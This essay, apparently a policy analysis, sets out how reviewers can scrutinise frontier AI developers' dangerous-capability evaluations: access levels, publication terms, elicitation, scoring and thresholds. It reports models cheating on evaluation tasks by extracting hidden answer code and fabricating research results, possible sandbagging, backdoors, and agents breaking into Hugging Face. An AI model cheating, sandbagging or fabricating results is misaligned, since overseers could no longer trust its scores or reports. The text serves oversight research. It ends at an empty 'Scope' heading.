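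SecureBio had 15 working days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. A reviewer could raise this with OpenAI, which has signed the Code. But the Code gives 20 days as an example, not a fixed minimum, and SecureBio already had a virology test ready to run. A short schedule is a reason to ask what the testers left out, though it doesn't show that they left out anything important.

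Signatories must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model. These evaluators must be independent, meaning they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A reviewer might ask whether Accenture, which has an arrangement to promote Anthropic's products, would meet that definition. The duty to use outsiders has two exemptions.

A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the new model is *similarly safe or safer* than a reference model that has been through the full assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.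 A flagship model that clearly outperforms its predecessor will rarely qualify. But an exempt model can apparently serve as the reference for the next one, so a series of minor gains could add up to a large one that no outsider has examined. A reviewer should therefore ask which model is the reference and when outsiders last tested a model in the series.

The other exemption is for developers who looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. They must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified the evaluators they identified. They must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A reviewer can ask when the call opened, who answered it, and how much the developer widened its safety margin to allow for that uncertainty.

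Critics can also use Appendix 3 without a regulator's help. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' elicitation with the appendix's requirements, and its *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) does the same for outside testing. Four of the eight (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) are not on the Commission's list of signatories. They have not promised to meet the standard, so a critic who applies it to them also has to argue that it is a good one.

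Appendix 3 repeatedly uses words like "adequate" and "appropriate". A reviewer who bases a challenge on one of them still has to explain why, for example, five attempts were too few for this risk. Objections are strongest when they rest on more concrete requirements, such as testing the model with tools that match those customers will have.

### How much depends on the company's word

McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. A reviewer who only reads a developer's report would have trouble catching similar manipulation, because a false report can be complete and describe an excellent evaluation. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that express how much confidence an outside audit justifies.

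At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues think that frontier developers should start at AAL-1 and that the most advanced should aim to reach AAL-2 soon.

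The two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At these levels, auditors would take fewer of the company's assumptions for granted and examine all of its relevant systems, processes and risks. They could rule out material deception by the company only at AAL-4.

When a developer cites an outsider's approval as a reason to trust its evaluation, a reviewer can ask which of the levels the outsider's work reached. If the outsiders tested the model for three weeks but accepted the company's account of its training without checking it, their approval supports the test results much better than it supports that account. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and want the finding to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. A developer who has changed the model since the audit should therefore have to explain why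 the finding still applies.

A high level describes the audit and not the thing audited. Auditors with complete access may find that the evaluation was poor.

### Does it support the claim?

In an invented example, a developer claims that its model could not meaningfully help a person with basic laboratory training make a known biological weapon. The developer plans to test the model on 120 problems that virologists have met in their work. Virologists who take the test average 40%, and the developer announces before testing the model that a score of 40% would count as crossing the threshold. The model scores 22%.

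The report meets all of STREAM's requirements, and the evaluation meets those of Appendix 3. The testers used a version of the model without safeguards, fine-tuned it on similar problems, let it search the literature and gave it many attempts. An independent team repeated the test and got 23%. Since the problems came from real laboratories, the score is a fair guide to how well the model would help virologists in practice.

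But the claim is about beginners, who would often get stuck on things so basic that no virologist would think of them as problems. None of the 120 questions covers these basics, and the model might answer every question about them correctly. It can be much worse than an expert and still know far more than a beginner, so a score of 22% is weak evidence about whether the claim is true.

A reviewer can make this objection without running the model. It is an undercutting defeater because the evidence is sound but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Adding detail to the report or repeating the test with better elicitation would not answer it. The developer could compare how well beginners do with and without the model, or narrow its claim to the help that experts would get. It could also drop the claim and apply the stronger safeguards.

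The Code requires an argument as well as tests. Signatories must give the AI Office a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. They must also leave a safety margin that allows for, among other things, under-elicitation. But the Code has no procedure for deciding whether the argument is good, so reviewers still need the methods of the previous section, such as listing the assumptions behind the claim and looking for defeaters.

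### Setting the threshold before the test

The developer in the virology example at least said in advance what score would change its mind. A developer who doesn't do this decides what the result means after seeing it. Nearly every score has an innocent explanation, so even an honest team under pressure to release can usually find one.

Suppose a developer would conclude that its model was below the threshold whatever the score turned out to be. It would reach that conclusion with probability 1 whether the model was below the threshold or above it, so the previous section's measure of evidence would be (1 − 1) / (1 + 1), or zero. A reviewer may still learn something from the score, but would learn nothing more from the developer's conclusion.

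When there are several tests, the developer also needs to decide in advance how to combine the results. In Reed and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have crossed a threshold defined as beating experts on any of the six tests, but not one defined as clearly beating them on all six. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual benchmarks, and OpenAI had set indicative thresholds internally, but none of the three reports gave concrete conditions that would have changed its overall conclusion. The Code only partly solves this. Signatories must define measurable risk levels, including at least one the model has not reached, but neither that rule nor Appendix 3 requires them to fix the decisive test score before running the test.

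Some developers prefer to weigh all the evidence together, which is reasonable because a threshold set months ahead may turn out to be wrong, for instance if the test was easier than expected. Reed and colleagues accept this and recommend that developers publish an *indicative* set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, while remaining free to revise it. That seems a sensible compromise, provided that a developer who changes a threshold after seeing the result also publishes the old threshold and the reason for the change.

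If the developer set no threshold, the reviewer can start by asking what result would have led to a different conclusion. A developer that can't name one has reported a score but hasn't ruled anything out. If it does name one, that threshold isn't fully convincing for this model because the developer chose it after seeing the results, but reviewers can use it for the next model.

The reviewer can also look for a threshold that predates the result, for example in the developer's safety policy or its earlier reports. Suppose the previous model scored 30% on a test where experts score 40%, and the developer called this reassuring because the model was below expert level. The new model scores 45%, and the developer stresses that answering questions is not the same as doing laboratory work. That is true, but it also applied to the previous model, so the reviewer can ask why the developer gives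 it weight only now.

A threshold that the reviewer invents after seeing the score is no better than one the developer invents, since anyone who wants to object to a score of 45% can propose a threshold of 44%. It is safer to work out the range of thresholds that a reasonable person could defend and see where the score falls. If that range is 60% to 80%, a score of 45% is below all of it, so the developer's failure to set a threshold doesn't affect the conclusion. If the range is 40% to 60%, the conclusion depends on a threshold that the developer never chose or justified, and the reviewer has a specific reason to call the rule-out claim unsupported.

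## What the reviewer may see and publish

The reviewer in the invented cyber evaluation could find the truncated output only because the developer had shared its logs. Without them, the reviewer could have said only that the report doesn't explain how the testing software returns output to the model. That named omission would put much less pressure on the developer, even though the underlying flaw is just as serious.

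Transcripts of the test show why the model failed each task, for instance because a tool broke or the model refused. A reviewer who also knows the elicitation settings, such as the time limit and the tools, can propose a rerun that changes only the suspect setting. But the reviewer usually can't demonstrate a higher capability without access to the model, preferably a version without safeguards.

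METR (2026) had non-public material when it reviewed a chapter of Anthropic's February risk report, so it could point out that the company had counted one missing survey response as negative. Someone who had read only the published summary could at most have asked how Anthropic counted the responses.

### How much detail the developer may demand

A developer shouldn't demand more detail from a reviewer than the access it grants allows. If it withholds the transcripts, it shouldn't reject an objection for not identifying which failures a faulty tool caused. It can hand the transcripts over, or check them itself and publish what it finds. Otherwise it should admit that its claim to have ruled out a dangerous capability depends on something no outsider has checked. Nobody should infer from a refusal to share transcripts that the model is dangerous, because developers also withhold things for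 commercial reasons.

One objection is that this rule rewards vagueness, because it holds reviewers who know less to a lower standard. A critic could quickly list forty things the report doesn't mention and demand an answer to each. An evaluator might turn down access so that it wouldn't be expected to be precise.

The rule can avoid most of this if it covers only material that the developer refused to share or never offered, and if reviewers have to say what they would look for in it. A reviewer might write, "We asked for the transcripts of the 28 failed break-ins to check whether the tools worked, and the developer declined." That is quite specific, even though it doesn't identify a flaw. If the developer then provides the transcripts, the reviewer has to find a fault in them or drop the point. The forty-item list also gets shorter, because an omission that couldn't change the conclusion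 still doesn't count.

It is harder to decide when a developer has refused access. A reviewer may turn down transcripts because the contract would let the developer block publication. The reviewer should probably sign if the contract protects only trade secrets and details that would help attackers. But a developer that insists on the right to suppress any unwelcome finding has in effect refused access.

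Access is also of little use if reviewers lack the time to use it. Three outside researchers investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers initially had two days on site, and six in total after two more visits. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

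### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three aspects: what reviewers can do with the model, what the developer tells them, and how long they have. It combines these into three access levels (ALs), each including everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
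|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Query it, read its reasoning, use versions without refusal training, switch off filters | Fine-tune it, change how it chooses words, see the probabilities it gives them | Inspect and alter its internal workings |
| Developer's own tests | Assertions about methods and results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Other information | Instructions and tools the model will have, sensitive topics in its training data, details of safeguards | Tool configurations, settings used when it runs | Breakdown of training data, design of scaffolding, filter thresholds |
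| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

At AL1, a reviewer can find out whether refusals caused a low score, because the developer supplies a version that doesn't refuse. But the reviewer can learn about the model only by sampling its answers, and may miss an ability that appears rarely. Suppose the model answers a dangerous question correctly 3% of the time. A reviewer who makes ten independent attempts has about a 26% chance of getting at least one correct answer (1 − 0.97¹⁰), while a user who makes a hundred has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). At AL2, the reviewer can often read the 3% directly from the model's probabilities if the answer is a single word or letter. These probabilities are less useful for a task that takes hundreds of steps.

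Under AL1, the reviewer also has to rely on the developer's word. If the developer says it tested repeated attempts and they made no difference, the reviewer can't check. OpenAI once gave METR an assurance of this kind, saying that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

With AL2, a reviewer can fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that prompting misses, and can criticise the developer's methods in detail. But the developer can describe only the methods it thinks it used. In the cyber evaluation, the developer didn't know that output had been truncated, so even an honest and detailed description would have left this out. To find such an error, the reviewer needs the transcripts, which Charnock and colleagues include only at AL3.

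AL3 should also help reviewers detect sandbagging and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a specific trigger. Looking only at a model's outputs has proved unreliable for finding backdoors. However, the evidence for inspecting a model's internals comes from open models, and as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed one. Even AL3 would not reveal that a developer had falsified its records, and it would not help if the developer substantially changed the model after giving it to the reviewers.

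Charnock and colleagues think AL1 may be enough for a minor update, while AL2 suits a release with a significant jump in capability and is "clearly within reach" for frontier developers now. They don't insist on the same level for every aspect, so a developer worried about model theft could keep model access at AL1 and still hand over full transcripts, with any hazardous details removed. The transcripts would often be more useful than access to the model's internals for specifying a flaw in the developer's test. They would be a poor substitute if the concern were a backdoor, which is very hard to find from outputs even with complete information about the training data.

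### Why developers hold back

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Reviewers can use the model's output probabilities to work out parts of its design, and those who work for several developers may carry knowledge from one to another. Someone could also steal the information reviewers hold. Supervising reviewers takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems by keeping the model on their own servers, giving reviewers temporary accounts, signing non-disclosure agreements and appointing one person to coordinate the work.

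Evaluators take precautions too. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. But METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed METR's public-facing systems in the other. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer could reasonably cite these incidents when asking for better security, but they are a weak reason to refuse access altogether.

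*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry submission on the second draft of the EU Code, is in the German parliament's lobby register and names no author. It objects to a duty to give outside evaluators, on request, "non-restrictive" access and enough time, engineering support and computing budgets. It argues that this duty goes far beyond the current norm, in which companies give selected assessors access under strict guidelines. It proposes that the Code recognise other kinds of outside assessment after release, such as independent research and bug bounties (rewards for reporting faults).

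The duty would be new by current norms, but that doesn't mean reviewers can do good work without the time and support. A bug bounty can't find a dangerous capability before the public has the model. The complaint about "non-restrictive" access is more reasonable, since a reviewer who needs transcripts doesn't need unrestricted use of everything. Under the final Code, access need only be "appropriate", which leaves much of this to negotiation.

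### Anthropic's three tiers

The negotiations in autumn 2026 were largely about publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Reuters saw a contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

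On 15 October, Anthropic announced three tiers, which Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is here, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report.
- Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluators can challenge these publicly.
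- The top tier adds access like an employee's, with similar publication rights. METR is the only organisation in it.

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and its models' architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers, but it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The rest of METR's staff can't see the team's work.

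Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. According to Infobae, METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR takes no payment for this kind of work, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers measure model use. METR depends on donations, and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It could presumably use that money to pay for public models, but only the companies can give it access to unreleased ones, so it still has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

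SecureBio's position seems weaker because it could find a specific fault in Anthropic's case about biological weapons and be unable to publish it without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. All four concern alignment and safeguards rather than claims that a model lacks dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology, but the terms would limit a capability reviewer in the same ways.

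Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Transluce has six weeks for its first assessment and about eight for the one planned for 2027. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi, who quotes the announcements at length, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

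OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It also approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It added that they can ask to talk to other employees.

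Several critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones is one of them, though its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The terms support the complaint, because people in Anthropic's top tier can talk to staff much as colleagues would, while Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone not on the approved list.

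The publication rules could make a precise challenge vague. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring tool was broken for a third of a training run. If Apollo can't find this in the records and OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo can publish only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would see something close to a general doubt instead of the specific fault the engineer described. Transluce faces a stricter limit and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

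### METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic

A study METR published on 5 November illustrates what can happen when a reviewer sees a great deal and can publish its conclusions but little of its evidence. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. Anthropic provided data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let METR interview staff. The study began well before the October tiers and ran under separate terms, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

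METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). The estimate of about 1.9 mentioned earlier compares growth in Anthropic's index of benchmark scores before and after October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

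Access clearly improved the estimate. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, had given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with other internal data and concluded, according to Scripps News, that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Someone who read only the public version could have suspected this but would have lacked the evidence to show it.

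METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In its summary of the redactions, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. METR included a table of the main evidence, showing what it could and couldn't discuss.

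Outsiders can still challenge some of the findings precisely. METR itself notes, for example, that the index measures tasks that are easy to grade, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. METR also notes that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive.

METR's conclusion about bottlenecks is much harder to challenge. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this and had changed its mind several times during the study. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis. An economist who expects data to run short can therefore only ask whether METR overlooked the problem, found a good answer to it, or misread an ambiguous chart.

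Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR is worried about. His full statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason is serious and may well justify many of the redactions, but outsiders can't judge how many. Publishing everything would have let other people try to fit the evidence together, though it might not have settled the matter, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to do so.

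A second reviewer with access to the unredacted evidence could check whether METR's conclusions follow from it, without giving competitors the details. This check would matter even more for a rule-out claim. The redacted evidence here supported a finding that was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown, although investors might have liked it because the company was about to go public. Readers have more reason to suspect that redactions hide the weak parts of the evidence when the conclusion lets the developer release a model with lighter precautions.

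## Finding the gaps in an evaluation

Anthropic's redactions kept outsiders from checking METR's analysis of bottlenecks, but readers still knew which step of the argument they couldn't see. A reviewer needs a similar list of the steps behind any rule-out claim, from the threat model to the product that the conclusion covers. One bad step can leave the conclusion unsupported even when the others are sound, so it makes sense to check them in order instead of starting with whichever number looks odd.

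| Link | Question to ask | Sign of a gap | Least evidence worth raising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who could do harm, by what route, and what stops them now? | The claim covers more routes than the developer considered | One overlooked route that fits the wording of the claim |
| Tasks | Would a dangerous model have to succeed at these tasks? | Many tasks need the same skill, or conditions differ from real ones | One difference, with a reason why a capable model might fail because of it |
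| Elicitation | Did the testers try as hard as users will? | Missing tools, single attempts, unexplained settings | A named tool or setting, or another team's higher score on the same tasks |
| Scoring | What counted as a success, a failure, a refusal or cheating? | The report gives one scoring rule where several are reasonable | A second reasonable rule that could move the result across the threshold |
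| Comparison with the threshold | Which result would have changed the conclusion? | Strong scores next to a reassuring conclusion | The score, a relevant comparison such as experts' results, and the missing step |
| Scope | Which model, tools and period do the results cover? | The product differs from what the developer tested | One difference that could raise the model's ability |

The minimums in the last column are suggestions, not an established standard. A challenge that meets them should be enough to make the developer explain itself, but not always to make it test again.

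### Threat model

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, its threshold for models that could replace rare experts, but also that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both judgements can be right, because a state laboratory that already employs such experts doesn't need a model to replace them but could still work faster with its help. A reviewer can therefore ask, without any test results, which threshold covers such a laboratory.

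Threat models also include beliefs about what stops people now, and these beliefs can go out of date. In 2025, a study by Active Site tested whether language models helped beginners with laboratory work. SecureBio and the research institute RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts to learn why the models had not helped more. One possible reason is that beginners lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing the work. But the models also frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire, and this was apparently a barrier too. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes could lower that barrier. A developer that cites the 2025 study to show that beginners couldn't make use of its 2026 model should have to explain why the result still holds.

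A reviewer who suggests that somebody might find another route should name the actor and outline the route, so that the developer can check whether its threat model covers them. If the details would help an attacker, the reviewer can send them privately.

### Tasks

When a developer uses a stand-in task, the reviewer should ask whether it is likely to overstate or understate the model's ability. The blogger Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Such a simulation might be easier than real work, for instance if samples never get contaminated, and a high score would then exaggerate the model's ability. It might also be harder, for instance if the software rejects an instruction that a human technician would have understood. Only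 the second error undermines a rule-out claim, because it understates the model's ability. One transcript showing such a rejection would be enough for the reviewer to raise the point.

OpenAI also uses a test called Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test draws on 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But people can plan useful experiments without being good at predicting the results, so a low score would be weak evidence that the model can't help with research.

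OpenAI calls both tests exploratory and already rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biology, so it isn't using them to claim that the model is below High. A reviewer should ask whether OpenAI relies on them to claim that the model is below Critical, the next level up.

### Elicitation

The clearest sign of weak elicitation is that someone else got a higher score from the same model. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives several examples. In one, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and reported scores of 0.24 and 0.21. METR had earlier got 0.51 from the predecessor on the same tasks. That is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for the same model, ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

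Anthropic had noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed that weaker elicitation explained the gap, which is plausible, although differences in the testing software could also have contributed. A reviewer with only these three numbers can't tell what caused the gap, but can still fairly ask the developer why another team got a score more than twice as high with an older model.

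The number of attempts a model gets can matter just as much. Google DeepMind gave its model one attempt at its only test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because someone could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. Allowing several attempts seems appropriate for tests of research ability, since people doing research can often keep the best of several results.

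Stein-Perlman also cites the benchmark that Project Naptime retested. The model tested wasn't dangerous, as Stein-Perlman concedes, but Meta, which ran the original test, had no good grounds for saying so.

A gap in elicitation can also be an inconsistency in how models are tested. In October 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on World Class Bio, one of SecureBio's tests, from 61.6% to 59.2%. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) explains that Astra had been able to search the web while the comparison models had not. The error made Astra look slightly stronger, but if only the older models had been able to search, it could have hidden an improvement.

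### Scoring

METR measures how well models work on their own by their 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

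The estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The way testers count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the testers discard those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Only the 40% figure puts its time horizon below the length of these tasks. METR's suite is sensitive to such choices because only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with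 no data for several informative long tasks.

None of the three rules is obviously right. A model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheated mainly on the hard ones. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

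METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A challenge should therefore address those grounds instead of the time horizon. For example, a reviewer could ask how far above the trend the model could have been without METR noticing, since a trend can't show that a particular model follows it.

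A reviewer could also propose a new test. It would be reasonable to rerun the long tasks with the known bugs fixed and the rules stated more clearly, because METR believes that prompts and exact task wording affect how often models cheat. OpenAI's own system card, as quoted by R&D World, also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

Refusals cause a similar problem. OpenAI's indicative threshold for High capability on a test of biorisk knowledge was 80%. GPT-Rosalind-6, its biology model for approved organisations, scored 78.3% without credit for refusals and 85.0% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. OpenAI uses the higher figure to estimate ability that safety training may hide. A developer that calculated only the lower figure could have reported that the model was just below the threshold.

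Infobae's figures also give a rough idea of how much ability refusals can hide. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, but it refused 9.4% of the questions on this test, while Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%. Presumably most of the 15-point difference between their scores comes from refusals. Counting every refusal as correct probably overestimates a model's ability, so a reviewer should ask for scores with refusals counted as correct and as wrong, and see whether the threshold lies between them.

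### When nobody can rule out sandbagging

METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, so a reviewer can't exclude sandbagging. But it would be unfair to demand proof that none occurred, because developers currently have no way to supply it. A reviewer can fairly ask narrower questions:

- *What did the developer look for, and where?* Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1's internal use found no sandbagging. Much of that use was presumably ordinary work, so the reviewer should also ask about the dangerous-capability tests, which Anthropic discusses separately in the same system card.
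- *Do the results fit the rest of the model's record?* If a model does well on harmless laboratory questions and badly on equally difficult questions about dangerous work, the developer should explain the drop. Refusals or gaps in the training data might account for it.
- *Did further training on the task change the score?* If a small amount of fine-tuning produces a large jump, the original score probably understated what the model could do, whatever the cause.
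- *Do results differ when the model voices suspicion of a test?* The developer can compare those transcripts with the others, although a model may be suspicious without saying so.
- *How much hidden ability could the conclusion tolerate?* If the threshold is 60% and the model scored 45%, the claim fails if the model showed only three-quarters of its ability (45 / 0.75 = 60).

Good answers would make sandbagging less likely but wouldn't rule it out. A developer that can't answer any of these questions is assuming that the model performed as well as it could, and should state that assumption next to its claim. An unexplained drop or jump in the model's scores is a much stronger reason for a challenge.

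### Comparison with the threshold

In the spring of 2025, developers often published strong results alongside reassuring conclusions. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help beginners create known biological threats. On one of four biology tests, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was nearly too easy to be useful. On the other three, it matched or substantially beat human experts. Stein-Perlman's main complaint, in a June 2025 critique, was that OpenAI never explained why these scores meant o3 was still below the threshold.

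Stein-Perlman found the same problem in cybersecurity. OpenAI reported that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, but it didn't say how many they would have to solve, and its Deep Research system had solved 70%. For three simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had already passed two of them.

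Anthropic also repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. But it thought Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities, so a weaker model could still be above the threshold.

These objections were specific, naming the test, the score and the missing step, but they didn't show that any of the models was dangerous. The companies could have answered most of them just by explaining how they interpreted their results and what would change their minds.

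System cards for 2026 models explain more, though unevenly. OpenAI now gives numbers for some biology tests. GPT-Rosalind-6 exceeded the High thresholds in three of four evaluations after adjustment for refusals, and OpenAI kept the model's High rating. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical evaluations, so a reviewer can still ask how OpenAI used the other four, especially in deciding that the model is below Critical.

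OpenAI classifies a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. A word like "many" leaves room for argument, but it gives the reviewer something definite to ask about. In August 2026, after new test results and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It gave up the claim that it could, rather than argue that the strong results were still reassuring.

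Anthropic now describes what a model would have to do to reach CB-1 or CB-2. It called its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models and held the same judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". This is useful, but a reviewer can't tell from it which result would have changed the decision. In November, thezvi was still asking that about Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic still argues by comparison. It based its conclusion that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research partly on the model doing worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. This is a better argument than the one about Sonnet 4, provided that Mythos 5 is itself below the threshold. A reviewer should first check whether it is, and then check whether the tests cover the relevant ability.

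One result for Mythos 5.1 fell within the range Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of people. Both reasons are sensible, but simulated targets might also be harder to influence than real people. The reviewer should therefore ask whether Anthropic would have called a low score inconclusive too. If it would have accepted a low score as reassuring, the test could only have supported the conclusion that the model was below the threshold.

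### Scope

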